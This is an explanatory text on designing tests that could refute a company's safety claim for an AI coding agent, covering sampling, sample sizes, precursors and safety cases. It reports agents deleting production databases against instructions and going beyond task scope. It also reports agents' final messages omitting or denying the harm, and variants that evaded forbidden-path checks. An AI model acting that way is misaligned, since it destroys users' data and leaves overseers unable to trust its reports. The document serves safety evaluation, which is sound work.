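The rules for choosing which cases to record can also hide harm. In CAST, patients took a drug for an average of three weeks before random assignment, so the trial had no placebo group for deaths in those weeks. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that the successor trial, CAST-II, which continued with moricizine, ended early partly because patients had an excess of cardiac deaths in their first two weeks on the drug. A trial that starts its comparison after the third week can't detect an excess of deaths that early.

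AI developers create a similar gap if they review sessions mainly when the safety features look bad. Suppose a company's reviewers read every session with a high danger rating and 1% of the rest, and 50 harmful sessions occur in each group. The reviewers find all 50 in the first group, but there is a 60% chance that they find none in the second. If they find none, every known harm will have a high rating, although half of all harm happened at low ratings. Finding no harm in a random 1% sample is compatible with up to about 300 harmful sessions among all the low-rated ones. To test the safe range, the company has to review a much larger random sample of low-rated sessions.

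A company can use two separate ways of finding harm to help estimate how much it is missing. Suppose user reports identify 40 harmful sessions, an independent review identifies 30, and 12 appear in both. The user reports included 12 of the review's 30 cases, or 40%. If they include 40% of all harmful sessions, there are about 100 in total. The two methods together found 58, so about 42 remain undiscovered. This estimate is too low if both methods tend to find the same obvious cases, and it leaves out any kind of harm that users don't notice and reviewers don't recognize.

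## A worked test plan that could refute a claimed feature set

Before running these tests, a company has to write down its claim in enough detail that a result could contradict it. Suppose the company sells a coding agent that runs commands, edits files and changes databases. It claims that three features determine the probability of a destructive action: the risk class of the request, the agent's write permissions, and whether a person approves the step.

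In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted the database behind a customer's live site, although the user had told it not to change anything without permission. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 72 agent incidents that caused real-world harm. The most common harm was data loss, with 32 cases. In 62 of the 72 incidents, nobody had attacked the agent.

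### Writing the claim so that it can fail

The outcome to measure is whether a session is destructive, meaning that it removes data that the user did not ask to remove and nobody can restore. A program should decide this by comparing files and database rows before and after the session, because the agent's own report is unreliable. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with one model and 18 of 49 with another.

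A fixed classifier assigns the risk class before the session starts, so the agent's actions can't change it. The permissions feature should cover everything the agent's credentials can reach, which may be more than its settings show. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had switched off approval for individual commands while their environments held credentials for production databases.

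Approval needs the most care because whether a person clicks "yes" depends on what the agent proposes. The feature should instead be whether software blocks every deleting or overwriting command until someone confirms it, which a tester can set in advance. An instruction in the conversation to wait for approval is not equivalent. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) recounts a case in which an agent deleted a user's emails without approval. According to the user, the agent lost the instruction to wait when it summarized its conversation history.

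*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for the test plan's scope. It contains a trial safety argument for a fictional robotics company that uses a coding agent. The argument's main claim covers three months and defines the agent's configuration by the model version, the permission set and the scaffold, which is the software that connects the model to its tools.

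The company should name the variables it expects to make no difference when S is held fixed. Here they are session length, language, the wording of the request, the scaffold, whether a backup exists, and whether the project's tests use the production database.

Published experiments already cast doubt on some of these. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks and counted actions outside the task's scope. Removing a paragraph that stated what the agent was allowed to do raised one model's rate from 0.0% to 17.1%. In a larger set of scenarios that also varied other factors, the effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points, which chance could explain. The scaffold mattered more. Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 1.1% of runs in a scaffold that asks before continuing, and in 5.4%, 10.4% and 27.7% of runs in three that don't. The company could attribute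 the gap between the first scaffold and the others to approval, which is on its list, but approval doesn't explain the fivefold range among the other three. Most out-of-scope actions destroy nothing important, so this is only indirect evidence about destructive ones.

The test database threatens the claim more directly. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Replit incident offline in two versions. When the project's tests used the production database, current models wiped its records in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database, the models wiped nothing in 15 sessions. If the agent's credentials reached production in both versions, the harm rate changed while all three features stayed fixed.

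**The largest tolerated departure.** With a margin of one percentage point, the complete claim might read:

*For version 3 of the agent in its current scaffold, used by paying customers over the next three months: at any fixed values of the three features, changing any listed variable moves the chance of a destructive session by at most one percentage point. When all three features are in their safe range, that chance stays below 0.1%.*

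The margin suits risky requests, where a few percent of sessions end in harm. It would be too loose for the safe range, where a rate could rise from 0.01% to 0.9% without exceeding it, so the claim has a separate ceiling there.

### The order of the tests

The company should start with tests that use data it already has, because an early refutation saves the cost of the later ones.

| Test | Part of the claim at risk | Assumption needed | Meaning of a failure | Meaning of a pass |
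|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for other predictors of harm in the log | No recorded variable predicts harm at fixed S | Accurate features; harm doesn't affect which sessions enter the log | S omits something, though the predictor may only be a sign of it | No recorded variable has an effect large enough for this log to show |
| Negative control | No hidden variable affects both S and harm | S cannot affect the control outcome | Logged harm rates may mislead about the effect of changing S | No sign of a confounder that also affects the control |
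| Compare settings | The harm rate at fixed S is the same everywhere | Same agent and definition of harm; shared values of S | An omitted cause differs between the settings | Covers only causes that differed between them |
| Assign the irrelevant variables at random | Changing them leaves harm within the margin | The changes leave S fixed; the test resembles real use | The variable affects harm, so S is not closed | The average effect is small under the tested conditions |
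| Search for the worst combination | Harm stays below the ceiling | The tester confirms the result on new cases | The ceiling is false | This search found no breach |
| Review a random sample of real sessions | The margin and the ceiling hold in use | Reviewers recognize harm | The claim is false where it matters | An upper limit for the sessions that occurred |

A pass means little if no agent could have failed the test. Wang and colleagues therefore first ran a scripted reckless agent, which had to cause the harm in the version with the suspected cause and in none of the versions without it. Qu and colleagues used cautious, moderate and overeager scripts, and kept a scenario only if the overeager script broke more rules than the cautious one.

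Experiments like this can be cheap. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 108 incident scenarios at $3.28 each, and rerunning them on a new model cost between $0.54 and $47. In a trial, their automated reviewers caught all eight faulty builds but also rejected 11 of 18 sound ones, so a company should budget for repairs.

### How many cases each test needs

To tell a harm rate p₁ from a rate p₂ at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of cases needed in each setting is about

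n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power. For the running example's rates of 2.4% and 6.0%, n is about 480 cases with S = 1 in each setting. If a quarter of requests are risky, the company needs about 1,900 requests from each setting to get that many cases.

For rates of 0.01% and 0.025%, n is about 122,000. The second rate is two and a half times the first in both comparisons, but harm is 240 times rarer in this one. The number of harmful sessions matters most, and in both comparisons the company can expect about 12 in one setting and 30 in the other.

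Several things raise these numbers:

- **Power.** At 80%, the test misses a real difference of this size one time in five. Raising the power to 95% takes about 800 cases per setting instead of 480.
- **Several comparisons.** If the company makes ten comparisons and tests each at the 0.5% level to limit false alarms, it needs about 820.
- **Several feature values.** Two risk classes, three permission levels and two approval rules make 12 combinations. Testing each one separately at these rates takes 12 × 480, or 5,760 cases per setting.
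- **Related cases.** Suppose each project supplies 20 sessions whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.1. The company then needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many, or about 1,400.

The last problem can be severe. Wang and colleagues found that differences between their scenarios accounted for 75% of the variance in harm rates and differences between models for 2%, so running one scenario 480 times is a poor substitute for running 480 different tasks.

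An experiment can need fewer sessions than a comparison of settings. Two settings may differ only partly in session length, but a tester can make every session in one group long and every session in the other short. The harm rates are then 10% and 2%, and about 135 sessions in each group are enough.

Showing that a difference is small takes more cases than detecting a large one. If the true rate is 2.4% in both settings, the company needs about 4,000 cases in each for an 80% chance of establishing that the rates differ by less than one percentage point. If only an increase matters, about 2,900 in each are enough. A company that can run only 480 cases can refute the claim if the difference is large, but it can't establish that the difference is within the claimed margin.

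The search for bad combinations has no fixed sample size, because the tester doesn't know what there is to find. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides a rule for when to stop, based on an upper limit on the chance that the next session contains a kind of failure nobody has seen yet.

The method treats testing as a bet, with a starting stake of 1, that fewer than 1% of sessions reveal a new kind of failure. Each session without one multiplies the stake by 1.01, and each session with one nearly wipes it out. If the true rate were 1% or more, the stake would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so if it gets there, the tester can reject a rate that high. This takes about 300 sessions if nothing new appears, as with the rule of three. The full method spreads the stake over many bets and starting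 dates so that early discoveries don't keep the upper limit on the rate high forever, which takes somewhat more data.

The tester may check the limit after every session and stop when it is low enough. The tester may also make fixes along the way, because a failure can count as known once an existing fix would prevent it. But the test tasks must come from the same distribution as real use, or differ from it in a known way. An unnoticed shift towards long sessions would invalidate this limit as well.

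### Precursor events

Few companies can run 122,000 sessions per setting for each comparison. Testers can instead count a precursor, a more frequent event that sometimes leads to the harm. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file management tasks. If the precursor occurred in 10% of sessions in one setting and 25% in another, about 100 sessions from each would be enough to detect the difference.

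This saving depends on a new closure assumption. If harm occurs only after the precursor, then

P(harm | s, w) = P(precursor | s, w) × P(harm | precursor, s, w)

Counting precursors measures only the first factor. Suppose agents delete files outside their task in 10% of sessions, whether or not a backup exists. With partial backups, one in 1,000 of these deletions permanently destroys data, and without backups one in 400 does. The harm rates are then 0.01% and 0.025%, but the precursor rates are identical, so the company would find no difference however many sessions it ran. As with surrogate endpoints, the precursor can replace the harm only if W has no effect on the second factor.

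*The Vulnerability With No CVE* gives the example of two agents that deleted tables from production systems during ordinary debugging. The deletions did no harm because both tables were temporary and the developers had meant to rebuild them. The controls did not distinguish temporary tables from critical ones, and the same command could have been disastrous in another task.

Road safety researchers have long studied near-crashes for the same reason. Guo (2010), in *Estimating Crash Risk Using Naturalistic Driving Study Data*, says near-crashes can be used only if they have the same or similar causes as crashes and the two rise and fall together across settings. Cameras and sensors in the study's cars recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. Their ratio didn't differ significantly with weather, lighting or the driver's age, but it did with traffic density, road alignment and road surface.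 In conflicts with the vehicle ahead, the driver reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of 14 crashes. A count of near-crashes therefore leaves out much of what determines whether a conflict ends in a collision.

In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) later studied hard braking, which phones and cars can record on a huge scale. They found that roads with more hard braking had more crashes in both Virginia and California. But the coefficient linking the two was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California, so a formula fitted in one state would predict poorly in the other. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) similarly concludes that near-miss measures are generally reliable for ranking severity but not for estimating absolute risk. An analysis for NHTSA, the American road safety agency, found that adding near-crashes to crash data made estimates more precise but consistently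 understated the risk from contributing factors.

The company can measure the second factor instead of assuming it is constant. *SCARCE* (2026) describes methods that calculate the probability of a rare failure by multiplying larger probabilities, each the chance of reaching the next stage on the way to that failure. For the coding agent, a tester could save sessions at the moment of an out-of-scope deletion and continue from there, with and without backups. Telling 0.1% from 0.25% takes about 12,000 continuations of each kind, a tenth of the original number. The saved sessions must be typical of those in which the precursor occurs. If the tester produces them with unusual prompts, the result may not apply to ordinary use.

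### Finding the missing variable

Suppose risky requests lead to harm 2.4% of the time in testing and 6.0% in a limited release, so the comparison of settings fails. The company knows that S omits something but not what. It can start with individual harmful sessions and ask which parts of each one mattered.

Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, developed a method for this using simulated car crashes. A neural network steers a car along a track with 15 to 19 obstacles, and the researchers can remove any of them and run the simulation again. They look for two kinds of explanation:

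- A **sufficient explanation** is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track.
- A **necessary explanation** is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the full track prevents the crash.

In one example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 reproduce the crash, and so do 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing 1 and 3 together does prevent it, although those two alone would not cause it. Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent the crash, but this explains little because 6 is the obstacle the car hits.

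Trying every set of obstacles takes too long. The algorithm first tries removing 50 random sets and notes which removals prevent the crash. It scores each obstacle by the smallest successful set that contains it, so an obstacle whose smallest such set has two members scores 1/2. It then removes obstacles in order of score until the crash disappears, and finally puts back any that didn't need to be removed. On one group of tracks with 19 obstacles, this took an average of 110 simulations, compared with 286 for a search through all sets in order of size. On harder tracks the reduction was proportionally smaller, for example from 3,169 simulations to 2,305.

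For the coding agent, the obstacles become parts of the session. Suppose a harmful session combined tests that use the production database, a summarized history that lost an instruction, and an urgent deadline. If the agent deletes data whenever the database is present with at least one of the other two, then the database alone is one necessary explanation, and the summary and deadline together are another. A tester who removed one element at a time would find only the database. The sufficient explanations are the database with the summary and the database with the deadline. They are useful for building new test cases because each is a small combination that produces the failure.

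Two differences make the coding agent harder to study. The car's simulation gives the same result every time, but an agent may delete the data in one run and not in the next, so the tester has to repeat each removal. If the original session ends in harm half the time, five harmless runs in a row would occur about 3% of the time even if the removal had no effect, and rarer harms need more repeats. Session length also varies by degree, whereas each element of the track is either present or absent. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) applies the same theory to variables that vary by degree.

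Wang and colleagues looked for causes in 208 harmful agent sessions. They stopped each session just before the first harmful step, changed one element, and let the model choose that step again five times. A change counted as revealing a cause only if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of equal length did not. They found at least one cause in 118 sessions. The most common causes were a task that asked for the harmful step (63 sessions) and an agent that never saw the hazard (53). In the other 90 sessions, no single change met the standard. Some of those may need two changes at once, like obstacles 1 and 3.

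Explaining one session gives the company a candidate for the missing variable. To learn whether that variable explains the gap between 2.4% and 6.0%, the company has to vary it at random in new sessions and check how often it occurs in each setting.

### Repairing the claim and testing it again

Once the company has found the missing variable, it can change the claim in three ways. Suppose the variable is session length.

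The company can add the variable to S if it can measure the variable before the agent acts. Adding it doubles the number of feature combinations to test, from 12 to 24.

The company can **narrow the scope** of the claim to short sessions. Software should then end or restart a session at the limit, because users won't know that the safety claim doesn't cover longer sessions.

The company can drop its claim of closure and claim only that risky requests lead to harm at most 10% of the time, whatever the session length. This is honest, but 10% may be too high to justify release.

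The company could also remove the hazard, for example by keeping production credentials out of the agent's reach. That would be a different system, so the earlier results wouldn't automatically apply to it.

The company needs to test whichever repair it chooses in settings it didn't use to find that repair. If it tries 20 irrelevant variables, each with an independent 5% chance of appearing to explain the gap, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A stand-in, such as task type for session length in the earlier example, can also explain the gap in the known settings and then fail in a new one. The company should set aside at least one customer group before it starts looking, and build another setting in which the suspected stand-ins vary independently of the real cause.

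A repair can fail in new conditions. Wang and colleagues tested defences that check an agent's actions, such as lists of forbidden paths, and harm occurred in 26 of 730 sessions across five models. They then wrote variants that got around the checks, in one case by moving data to a path that wasn't on the list, and harm occurred in 98 of 352 sessions. The variants covered only some of the scenarios, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but a check that works on the cases it was built for may miss the same harm in a different form.

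The company should rerun the random assignment and the comparison of settings after each change to the model, the scaffold or the permissions. Retraining can change how the agent responds to any variable, including those that passed. When Wang and colleagues ran 63 of their scenarios on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for five other models. It avoided the harm in five scenarios where at least four of the others had caused it. An update can also make an agent worse, and a variable that was harmless before may start to matter even if the average improves.

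### Where the claim enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the usual layout, with a main claim at the top, narrower claims that support it, and evidence at the bottom.

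The feature claim belongs between the evidence and the claims above it, because the company relies on that claim when it uses harm rates from testing to predict harm rates after release.

The trial case by Barrett and colleagues shows how demanding those higher claims can be. Its main claim is that the agent's chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000, where unacceptable harm means a death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million. They divide this allowance among several kinds of harm and allot 1 in 40,000 to mistakes made without malice or scheming. If the agent ran 1,000 sessions in those three months, the chance of such a mistake causing unacceptable harm could be at most 1 in 40 million per session. By the rule of three, the company would need about 120 million harmless test sessions to show this directly. The case therefore also has to rely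 on other safeguards, such as backups and limits on what the agent can reach.

A failed test is a defeater, a reason to doubt one of the case's claims or steps. If the harm rate at fixed S is 2.4% in one setting and 6.0% in another, the company can no longer use test rates to predict rates in use, and every claim that depends on that step loses its support. The main claim may still be true. Backups could keep the losses small even if the agent deletes files more often than expected, but the company then needs separate evidence that the backups work in the sessions where the features fail. One of the 18 defeaters that Barrett and colleagues list for their own case is that several safeguards might share a failure mode. Long sessions could be an example if they make an agent both more likely to delete data and more likely to lose an instruction to ask first.

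*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater. It covers how the problem was found, the system version, the conditions in which the defeater applies, the remaining risk and the events that should prompt a review. For the failed comparison, the card would name version 3 of the agent, give the two harm rates and limit the finding to risky requests. It would also list any change to the model, the scaffold or the typical session length as a reason for a new test. Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety case has to stay current until the system goes out of use, so the card should remain on file after the repair.
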